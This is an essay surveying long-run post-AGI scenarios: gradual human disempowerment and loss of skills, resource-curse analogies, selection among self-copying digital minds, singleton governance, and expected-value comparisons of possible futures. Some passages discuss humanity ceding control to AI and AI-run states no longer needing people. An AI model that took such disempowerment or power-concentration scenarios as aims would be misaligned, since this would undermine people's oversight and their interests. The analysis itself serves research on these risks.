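People may also lose the skills they would need to take control back. A student who expects AI to do most translation won't train as a translator, and a publisher who then can't find one will buy the AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loss in government, where officials rush from one visible crisis to the next until nobody has the expertise to question what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest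 AI decisions. The model is too simple for these figures to serve as a forecast.

### The intelligence curse, tested on Norway

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI's effect on powerful people's incentives to that of oil. Economists and political scientists speak of a resource curse when a country's natural wealth leaves its people worse off. One proposed cause is that a rentier state, which gets most of its income from resources such as oil, has little need for productive citizens. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago points out that a state will build schools if education raises people's earnings and therefore its tax revenue. The state loses that reason if its income comes from natural resources or data centres instead.

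Norway is on Drago's list of rentier states, but it doesn't neglect its citizens. It found oil in 1969, saved much of the income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and limits what it spends from the fund to roughly the fund's expected return. Its schools and hospitals are among the best in the world. So a large income that doesn't come from people's work need not lead a government to neglect them.

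Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which probably explains much of its success. But in a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter objects that comparing Norway with the Congo proves little about institutions, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Studies of many countries are more informative. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil has helped keep autocracies from becoming democracies, but only since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

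These findings suggest that oil does more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down democracies. They also suggest that the damage is more often political than material. *Position* says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi citizens have free health care and pay no income tax on their wages. What they lack is a national election. (Economists also use "resource curse" for the idea that oil crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, finds that the experience of Norway, Chile and Australia doesn't support it, but that idea has little to do with how governments treat people.)

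Norway's good institutions survived its oil windfall, but this is less reassuring about AI than about oil, because the government still needs Norwegians. Most adults have jobs, taxes pay for most public spending, and Norwegians staff the army and the ministries. Norway's institutions have never been tested without the leverage this gives the public. Even Saudi Arabia's rulers need human soldiers and officials. No country has ever been as independent of its people as an automated state would be, so the history of oil could lead us to underestimate the danger.

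### Resistance, votes and property

People would probably resist these changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios don't specify the social mechanisms that would produce their outcome. They include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political opposition. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. People also act on their expectations. For example, a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing. Similarly, workers who believe that AI will make them powerless may organise years before it does.

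This is a fair criticism of any scenario where society moves smoothly towards disaster. The conflict Jedlička expects could end in sensible laws or in civil war, so it makes the future harder to predict but not necessarily safer. Past resistance also relied on leverage that AI would remove. British workers won shorter hours in the nineteenth century partly because factory owners could not run the mills without them. Opposition is therefore much more likely to succeed if it comes while employers and governments still need people.

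Retired people are the best evidence that people can keep their influence after they stop working. They earn few wages, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, because they vote and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, there would be no younger workers to defend everyone else. Well-aligned AI might defend people instead, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that can argue for their interests as fast as other AIs act.

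Property could help too, though Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that it would be enough. English aristocrats owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but still lost their power to entrepreneurs. Someone with shares in every new company would keep up better than someone with only land, as long as courts enforced shareholders' rights. The aristocrats also stayed fairly comfortable as they declined, and many people would happily give up their influence over the economy to live that well. But the aristocrats could rely on a state run by people who respected their titles to land.

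Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated about a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a less extreme outcome, in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, and treats it as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad). Kulveit and colleagues don't give a probability, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence. They propose measuring AI's share of the economy and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect rules that limit AI to be mostly stopgaps.

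### Selection for minds without joy

Votes and property might protect people for a long time, but competition could eventually change which kinds of mind exist. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a world of digital minds that can copy themselves. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes decades, but a successful digital mind could have a million copies within a week. If nobody controls the process, the most common minds will soon be those best at paying for more copies.

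Suppose two populations of digital minds start out equally rich and grow at the rate g = sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, A = 1 is output per unit of capital and d = 0.05 is depreciation. The first spends heavily on music, friendship and rest, reinvests 30% of its output and grows by 25% a year. The second does almost nothing but work, reinvests 70% and grows by 65%. The second is 16 times as rich as the first after ten years and about 66,000 times as rich after forty. By then almost everyone alive belongs to a culture without music, even though neither population attacked the other.

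Music and humour could disappear even though they are useful today. Bostrom suggests that they may have evolved partly as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail. A person who is quick and funny probably has a healthy brain. Minds that could inspect one another's code would not need such displays, so people who kept telling jokes would put themselves at a disadvantage.

Competition might also eliminate consciousness. Bostrom imagined minds that save money by handing over their mental functions one by one to specialised modules, much as a firm outsources its accounts. If no module is conscious and nothing joins them in the way consciousness requires, the economy could thrive with no one to enjoy it. He later called such a world a Disneyland without children. It is an open question whether this could happen. Consciousness evolved, so it probably either helps with something useful or is a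 by-product of it. But a brain may need consciousness for a task that a computer can do without it.

### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson has a more favourable view of competitive futures. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", digital copies of human brains. Since anyone can copy a good worker, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, many live only briefly, and nearly all work most of the time. Hanson still thinks most would find their lives worth living, as he believes most poor people in history did. Ems never go hungry or fall ill, and they live in beautiful virtual surroundings.

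One argument for Hanson's view is that an em who loves its work will usually do it better than one who has to be driven, so competition would tend somewhat to favour contentment. But fear also motivates well, which is presumably why humans evolved to feel so much of it. Hanson's ems also start out as complete human minds. Bostrom worries about a later stage, when engineers know how to remove parts of a mind. He and Hanson therefore disagree less about ems than about how long anything like a human mind would remain the cheapest way to get work done.

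Hanson also worries about too little competition. He argues that harmful customs used to die out with the societies that held them, and that modern societies can drift into bad habits because so few cultures now fail. But competition removes only the customs that make a society weaker, so customs that make people miserable but productive can survive it.

Hanson's broader complaint is that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the values of the future. Past generations had no such control over us, and most of us are glad. Carlsmith discusses this complaint at length and finds parts of it unconvincing, but he thinks Hanson has identified a real reason for discomfort.

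### Agents that only want to grow

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that human workers can't compete with advanced AI in the long run. Human values might still compete if AI worked on their behalf, much as a security guard hired to protect a child acts on the parent's values. So he asks whether good values would still lose if alignment were solved and AI did all the work.

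Many contests are wasteful for everyone in them. Two civilisations racing to settle the galaxy may burn up stars to get ahead, although both would prefer to go slower. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would want to save the stars for that purpose. Competitors could gain by agreeing to slow down, and better technology may make such agreements easier to enforce.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described the strategy-stealing assumption, which gives a reason to expect good values to remain competitive. It holds that a kind agent can gain resources in any way a paperclip maximiser can, and that the two need to act differently only when they use those resources to make happy lives or paperclips. If so, kindness does not put an agent at a disadvantage in competing for resources.

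Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to live in that galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They also could not bargain with the locust to slow down, because using up resources quickly is its goal.

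Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or torture, have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to reflect while a rival pushes ahead. Carlsmith also cautions against relying on the success of liberal democracies, since that record covers only about a century and a tiny fraction of possible political systems.

A world of locusts might still contain conscious minds. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit one another, and any mind that can model itself might be conscious. Carlsmith compares such a world to wild nature, which some people find beautiful and others find full of suffering. He doubts that love would survive in any form that included kindness to the weak, and concludes that the best futures would have to stop locusts from gaining much power.

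### Patience and defence

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that locusts would gain hardly any advantage in a race through space. The altruists he imagined would expand as fast as they could, burning whatever fuel was worth burning, and would start creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies available to them. A self-copying probe must already carry an enormous amount of technical knowledge, so instructions to do something worthwhile at the end would add very little. Shulman suggested that they might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over a journey of ten billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which light crosses in less than four days.

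An advantage that small would be decisive in an endless race, but this race has to end because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. The growth formula also shows how little a small advantage matters over a limited period. If one population reinvests 30% of its output and another 29%, with A = 1 and d = 0.05 as before, the first is only about twice as rich as the second by the time it has grown a billionfold. After that, growth would slow for lack of room. Giving up a little growth therefore hardly weakens a population's competitive position, though giving up a lot weakens it severely.

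Shulman also thought the altruists' goals could survive the journey, because error-correcting codes can prevent nearly all the copying mistakes that drive evolution in animals. Hanson agreed that the plan could work for a group patient enough to first compete as hard as everyone else. People rarely have that much self-control, but an engineer might be able to build it into a probe.

This is a strong answer to the claim that selection must destroy all value, as long as the altruists can keep what they reach. A commenter on the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* puts the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%. Stars are far apart, so an attacker has to use a lot of resources to send forces over huge distances, while the owner can defend with a small part of the local resources. On this view, leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, rather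 than nearly all of it. The commenter admits that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets.

The same commenter estimates a 40% chance that someone could deliberately cause vacuum decay. In this hypothetical process, space would fall into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at close to the speed of light, destroying everything in its path, including any fortress. These percentages are informal judgements about physics that nobody has been able to test, so they are more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting what will happen.

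Shulman's argument also has little bearing on the present century. People on Earth can't put off spending on themselves until a race is over, because they need to eat during it. And his probes pursue good values only because somebody with good values launched them, which might never happen if people had already lost their influence on Earth.

### A single authority or many powers

Bostrom (2004) concluded that if uncontrolled evolution leads to a terrible outcome, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It could tax the fastest growers, pay for music and rest, and stop anyone from building locusts. A weaker authority would eventually lose to someone outside its control. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) adds that such an order could be good, bad or neutral, and that it might solve coordination problems that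 many independent powers could not.

But a singleton is the surest route to lock-in because it would have no foreign rivals. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls a future with one vastly superior AI "AI monotheism" and one with many competing AIs "AI polytheism". Carlsmith's talk compares an authority that suppresses every possible rival to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. Enforcing a ban on locusts would also require someone to decide who counts as one. A religious community that wants as many children as possible might qualify, and finding out for certain could mean inspecting everybody's mind.

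Treaties could limit competition without creating a world ruler, but they depend on effective inspections. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by two rivals. However, the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Locusts would not willingly sign a treaty, but everyone else could agree not to create them.

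Such an agreement might have to work almost perfectly, since nobody could catch a probe that had left at close to the speed of light. If each power independently has a 2% chance of launching locusts, the chance that none does is 96% with two powers but less than 2% with 200. Stopping all 200 would require control of every launch site on Earth and beyond. Bostrom counts global rules with effective enforcement as a kind of singleton, so a treaty strong enough to solve the problem comes close to being the singleton it was meant to avoid.

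A singleton that controlled interstellar launches could still be much narrower than a world government. American states may not wage war on one another or tax one another's goods, but they set most of their own criminal and family law. Similarly, a treaty could control launches and leave religion, politics and family life alone, so that only the launch rules would be hard to change. But an agency able to stop any launch could use the same force to demand more. The treaty's members could reduce that danger by keeping the inspectors and weapons under separate national command, though they might then fail to act together when someone broke the rules.

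A balance of power also avoids a single ruler, because several powers are each strong enough to resist the others. It is hard to maintain when AI lets one power grow several times as fast as the rest. It also protects its participants better than it protects outsiders. Three great powers of eighteenth-century Europe preserved the balance between them by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. In a balance between AI-run states, people without economic or military power could be as vulnerable as Poland was.

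In space, the balance would be much more stable if defence were as easy as it must be for Shulman's argument to hold. A civilisation that devoted half its output to art and leisure might settle fewer stars than its neighbours, but it could keep the ones it had without conquering anyone or asking a world government for protection. If attack is easier, such a civilisation would need powerful allies or a common authority. And if vacuum decay is possible, even a perfect balance would fail the first time anyone triggered the decay, so some form of policing would have to reach everywhere.

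## How much is at stake: comparing possible long-run futures

A world authority strong enough to stop locusts could also become a permanent dictatorship. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely each outcome is and how much worse one would be than the other. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how bad each outcome would be, so a common way of measuring helps.

### Civilisation's value as a curve

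Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a graph with time along the bottom and the value humanity is producing at each moment up the side. For a utilitarian, that value is happiness minus suffering, but art, knowledge or equality could count too. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If the future lasts τ years and an average year produces v̄ units of value, the total is

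V = v̄ × τ.

If humanity lasts a million years, for example, and an average year is ten times as good as this one, the future is worth 100,000 times as much as this century.

This method assumes we can add up value from different times, which rules out some moral views, such as the view that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who will ever live. It also counts value equally whenever it occurs. Economists often discount later benefits, but Ord follows most moral philosophers in thinking that a person's happiness doesn't matter less because it comes later. The curve leaves out parts of morality that aren't about value, such as rights.

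Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve. In the table, v(now) and v(end) are the values of a year now and at the end of civilisation.

| Change | What happens | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens t years earlier | (v(end) − v(now)) × t | −v(now) × t |
| Speed-up | Everything happens k times as fast | (v(end) − v̄) × (1 − 1/k) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/k) × τ |
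| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount g | g × τ | Not affected |
| Enhancement | Every year is k times as good | (k − 1) × v̄ × τ | Not affected |

Suppose civilisation will spend tens of thousands of years at a level with almost no value, then reach a high level and stay there for a million years, until an asteroid destroys it. Raising the high level by 1% would add as much value as 10,000 more good years. Reaching that level 10,000 years earlier would add the same amount. If the early level were half as good as the later one, humanity would have to arrive 20,000 years earlier to match the 1% improvement.

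Arriving early has no value in this example if the end also comes earlier by the same amount. That could happen if humanity eventually destroys itself with something it invents, because faster progress would bring that invention sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that faster progress is good in the long run. He suggests advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, which might mean developing defences against engineered plagues before the means to make such plagues.

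Permanent improvements are also rarer than they look. If one chemist discovers a drug ten years before another would have, patients benefit from the earlier discovery for only ten years. Even farming, for all its effects, arose independently in at least five places. A permanent improvement has to be something that would never have happened otherwise. Improving people's values might qualify if it happened just before those values became locked in. Preventing extinction qualifies much more easily, because nobody can reverse extinction later. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, so it is worth as much as making every future year 1.25% better.

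### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already applied the same arithmetic to space settlement. Stars are pouring energy into empty space, and he argues that a mature civilisation could use it to support happy lives. He estimates that the local supercluster contains 10^13 stars and that an average star could sustain 10^10 people. That makes 10^23 people at a time, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10^13 potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

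Bostrom takes this as a reason to prioritize safety over speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Nobody is likely to delay technology by more than decades. For someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, even a tiny effect on safety therefore matters more than any realistic effect on speed.

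The conclusion also holds for non-utilitarians who value friendship, beauty and noble character, as long as they don't think one person's good life counts for less because many others have good lives too. But it only separates a future that is achieved from one that is lost, and gives little indication of which of the possible futures humanity would get.

### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates those two questions. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives this century without losing nearly everything of value, multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. He measures the second factor, which he calls flourishing, as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing:

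0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

If survival were certain, the total would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If survival stayed at 80% but the future after it were as good as possible, the total would be 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is 361 if survival is 95% and flourishing is 5%, 4 if survival is 80% and flourishing is 50%, and 1 if both are 80%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how good the future will be by default, and 10% flourishing is a pessimistic figure for a world that has avoided every catastrophe.

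The ratio also compares complete success at each goal, which nobody can achieve. For smaller steps, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of survival on MacAskill's figures, so improving survival is still better if it is more than eight times as easy. It may well be, because people know roughly how to reduce the risk of a pandemic but not how to make the next million years 1% closer to perfect. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. In his favour, almost everyone already wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while very few people work on the quality of the distant future.

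### How one mistake could forfeit most of the value

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series by MacAskill and Moorhouse, defends the low figure for flourishing. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in and around our solar system. They are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, and nature has recovered. Most of us would be delighted with this future, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could still fall far short of the best feasible one.

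They measure value using gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Their claim that the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5 therefore means that the coin flip would be better. They admit this isn't intuitively obvious. They also don't say anyone should take the gamble, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives even for a better expected outcome.

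Their main reason is that a society can be badly wrong without noticing. Slave-owning societies mostly thought slavery was normal, and people today could be making equally serious mistakes. Humanity keeps tens of billions of farm animals in misery each year, and someone who thinks abortion is murder believes more than 70 million murders happen each year.

A future society could make such mistakes on a much larger scale, and no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. If most future minds are digital and people own them like any other software, most of the population might live much worse lives than they could have. Giving digital minds full voting rights might also be a mistake, because they could soon outnumber everyone else, and much of what people value might disappear. A civilisation might also fill the galaxy with minds in constant bliss, which would be close to ideal if pleasure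 is all that matters, but an enormous waste if knowledge and friendship matter too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a simple model of why one such mistake could be so costly. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03.

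A one-in-a-thousand success in this model scores about 0.48, so the average future is only about 7% as good. Human lives can be similar, in that someone with loving friends and an excellent job may still have a poor life because of severe chronic pain.

The factors may not be independent. A society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other moral questions well too. If all five factors always took the same value, the average product would be 1/6, or about 17%, which is more than twice as good but still low. The result would be far more hopeful if the contributions added up instead of multiplying, as those of humour and music seem to do. The model also assumes that nobody is trying very hard to reach the best outcome. The next section considers whether people would come to agree on the good and aim for it.

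### Does value grow in proportion to resources?

Another argument for the low figure assumes a linear view of value, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. On this view, a galaxy full of happy people is billions of times better than a solar system full of them. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

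Filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Even if he was exaggerating, the best experiences seem much better than ordinary good ones, and minds unlike ours might have better ones still. On a linear view, a civilisation that used the whole reachable universe for merely pleasant lives could still lose most of the possible value.

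Many people will find the linear view hard to accept because it implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. An alternative is that value has an upper limit, and that a wonderful solar system would already be most of the way to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most versions of this alternative make a near-best future just as hard to reach as the linear view does.

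If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with everything else in it. A curve that flattens out is almost straight over a very short stretch, so in practice value would still rise in proportion to the resources humanity used.

Suppose instead that the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and that one excellent solar system reaches more than half of that limit. Much then depends on how we combine good and bad. If we total them separately and limit each in the same way, one solar system's worth of misery subtracts more than half of the maximum, even in a civilisation that has made 10^22 other star systems wonderful. Only a future with almost no suffering would then be close to the best possible.

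If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable solar system hardly matters, and many futures are close to the best. But this leads to another strange result. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that views on which a near-best future is easy to reach are probably wrong. They show that these views have odd implications, but the linear view does too, and it is far from clear which implications are worse. Someone who would choose the guaranteed utopia over the 0.001% gamble has a good reason to put flourishing well above 10%.

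### Where four futures fall on the scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the disagreement with three utilitarian views. The numbers below are theirs, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The comfortable future is the common-sense utopia, which is mediocre only compared with the better futures that were possible.

| Future | No limit on good or bad | Both good and bad limited | Only good limited |
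|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comfortable, in one solar system | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The futures rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them are very different. If value has no limit, a comfortable future is barely better than extinction. If goodness has a limit but badness does not, a 0.01% chance of the worst future is enough to cancel out a near-certain chance of the best one.

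These distances affect what people should do. A cautious plan might have a 5% chance of the best future, 90% of the comfortable one and 5% of extinction, while an ambitious plan might have a 70% chance of the best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of the worst. If value has no limit, the ambitious plan scores 0.60 and the cautious one 0.05. If both good and bad have limits, the cautious plan scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.60. If only the good has a limit, the ambitious plan scores about −999, far worse than extinction.

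Someone unsure which view is right can't simply average the three columns, because setting the gap between extinction and the best future at 1 in every column assumes that the same amount is at stake on each view. MacAskill and Moorhouse try several methods of comparing the stakes. One strongly favours caution, another strongly favours ambition, and a third makes the two almost equal. They think the more plausible methods give extra weight to the unlimited view, but they don't want to draw strong conclusions.

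Where a permanent dictatorship ranks among possible futures depends largely on the dictator and on what matters. Suppose a dictator rules a million star systems whose inhabitants are happy because he designed them to adore him. If happiness is all that matters and value grows with resources, this could be far better than a free and comfortable solar system. If the value of a life depends on freedom, it could rank well below that solar system, and perhaps below extinction. A dictatorship on Earth whose subjects are well fed but bored and frightened would rank below the free and comfortable solar system on nearly every view, but it would still be better than extinction if their lives were worth living.

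A future with vast suffering may also contain vast happiness. Suppose nine people in ten live very happily and one lives in misery, with each miserable life as intensely bad as each happy life is good. If happiness and suffering count equally and extinction counts as 0, the total for every ten people is 9 − 1 = 8, which is much better than extinction. In a draft estimate that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. The total is still 5 if suffering counts four times as much, but it falls to −1, worse than extinction, if suffering counts ten times as much. If nearly everyone were miserable, almost all views would rank this future below extinction.

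A strict negative utilitarian, who thinks that only suffering matters, would rank extinction first, because even the comfortable future contains some suffering and extinction contains none. Very few people accept this ranking when they think about their own families, but many accept the weaker claim that no amount of happiness could make up for a billion years of torture. Those who accept it should worry much more about the worst futures than about missing the best ones.

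### Risks that return every century

The calculations so far treat survival as something humanity achieves once. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that humanity faces the risk again every century. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, making about 10^16 lives, and concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This is correct if he means the total risk over the billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many people who work on these risks estimate 15 to 20% for this century, about 100,000 times higher. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require a huge cut in the risk per century, mostly in future centuries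 that people alive today can do little about.

Later dangers also reduce the value of surviving this one. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive another

(1 − r)/r

centuries, which is 4 if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, raises these figures to 5 and 100. In both cases a perfectly safe century gains humanity only one extra century on average.

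Thorstad applies this reasoning to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biological disasters by 1%. In the most favourable version, the programme saves a year of life for about 13 cents. The cost rises to $50 if the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, and to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. He also thinks such estimates may assume too many future people, since standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion.

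His correction matters less to the choice between improving survival and improving flourishing. Raising the expected future from four centuries to five is a 25% improvement, the same as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. A shorter future reduces the value of a lasting improvement in flourishing by the same proportion, so the ratio of 36 still holds. The correction does weaken the argument for putting the distant future ahead of malaria nets.

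The correction matters much less if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million per century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about a million more, so removing the present risk adds about 200,000 centuries in expectation. Even if this scenario has only a 1% chance of being true, it contributes 2,000 centuries. Thorstad mostly leaves this possibility aside. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the case for reducing these risks, and gives 10^52 as an example of how many people the future could hold. With numbers that large, small chances of a long and safe future dominate the calculation. Some people accept this as how expected value works, while others take it as a sign that expected value is a bad guide when the probabilities are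 tiny and nobody can check them.

Thorstad's other objection, that we often can't tell whether a lasting effect will be good or bad, applies to these calculations too. Suppose a law has a 51% chance of making each of the next million years 1% better, and a 49% chance of making each of them 1% worse. The expected benefit is still worth 200 good years. But nobody can tell a 51% chance from a 49% one in such a case, and if the chances are reversed, the expected harm is just as large. This objection applies less to preventing extinction, but preventing extinction is good for the long run only if the future will be good on balance, which someone who gives great weight to suffering may doubt.

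### Counting only people who are alive now

Many people think we have strong reasons to help people who exist but no reason to create more people. On the simplest version of this view, only people alive now count, so the trillions of future lives that the stars could support do not affect how much is at stake. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who accepts this view has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before advanced technology arrives.

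Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a cure for ageing everyone alive now will follow them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

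(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Waiting is often better than either, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 18%, which raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But about one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies in the meantime, which almost cancels the gain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months in this case, and at 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%. In both cases, the chance that everyone will die is still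 about 19% at launch.

Changing the assumptions usually changes the delay by only a few years. If people care 3% less about each later year, the delay in the 50% case rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, it falls to 6.7. It rises again to 8.4 if extra years matter less to someone who already expects a long life. That declining value may be why few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Very long delays are best only if the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk stays at 99%, the best choice is never to launch.

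Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into secret military projects. He doesn't claim his models settle what governments should do.

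Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and on Bostrom's account older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people because they have less time to wait. But people care about more than their own lifespan, and many would refuse a 97% risk of killing everyone because they want their grandchildren to grow up or humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since young people also want their grandparents to live.

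His simple models include success and immediate death, but they leave out other futures on the scale, such as a dictatorship in which people survive and suffer. Medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep a tyrant's prisoners alive that long. If the medicine reached only a tenth of people, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%.

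Bostrom's two papers differ greatly on how much delay is worth accepting for safety because they count different people. In the 2003 paper, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. In the simplest 2026 model, with a 20% risk, it is worth about six months. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the later paper and says that a full answer would have to consider them. For anyone who expects the future to be as large as the 2003 paper estimates, whether future lives count at all matters much more than how much weight each one gets, and even a small weight leads to an answer close to that paper's. If each future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, a second of delay would still lose the equivalent of ten billion present lives on his cautious 2003 estimate, while about two people die of all causes in that second.

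## Keeping the future open: reflection, compromise and timing

Delay is worthwhile only if people use the time well. Ord and MacAskill have both suggested using it for what they call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then put off irreversible steps, such as settling the galaxy, until it had worked out what is worth wanting. In Ord's *The Precipice*, the long reflection is the middle stage of a plan that ends with humanity fulfilling its potential.

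Waiting would forfeit very little territory. The expansion of the universe puts roughly one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a reflection lasting 10,000 years would lose about 0.0002% of them. The harder problem would be keeping the peace for that long. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a war or coup ends the reflection, the reflection has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. According to *What is the "long reflection"?*, proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

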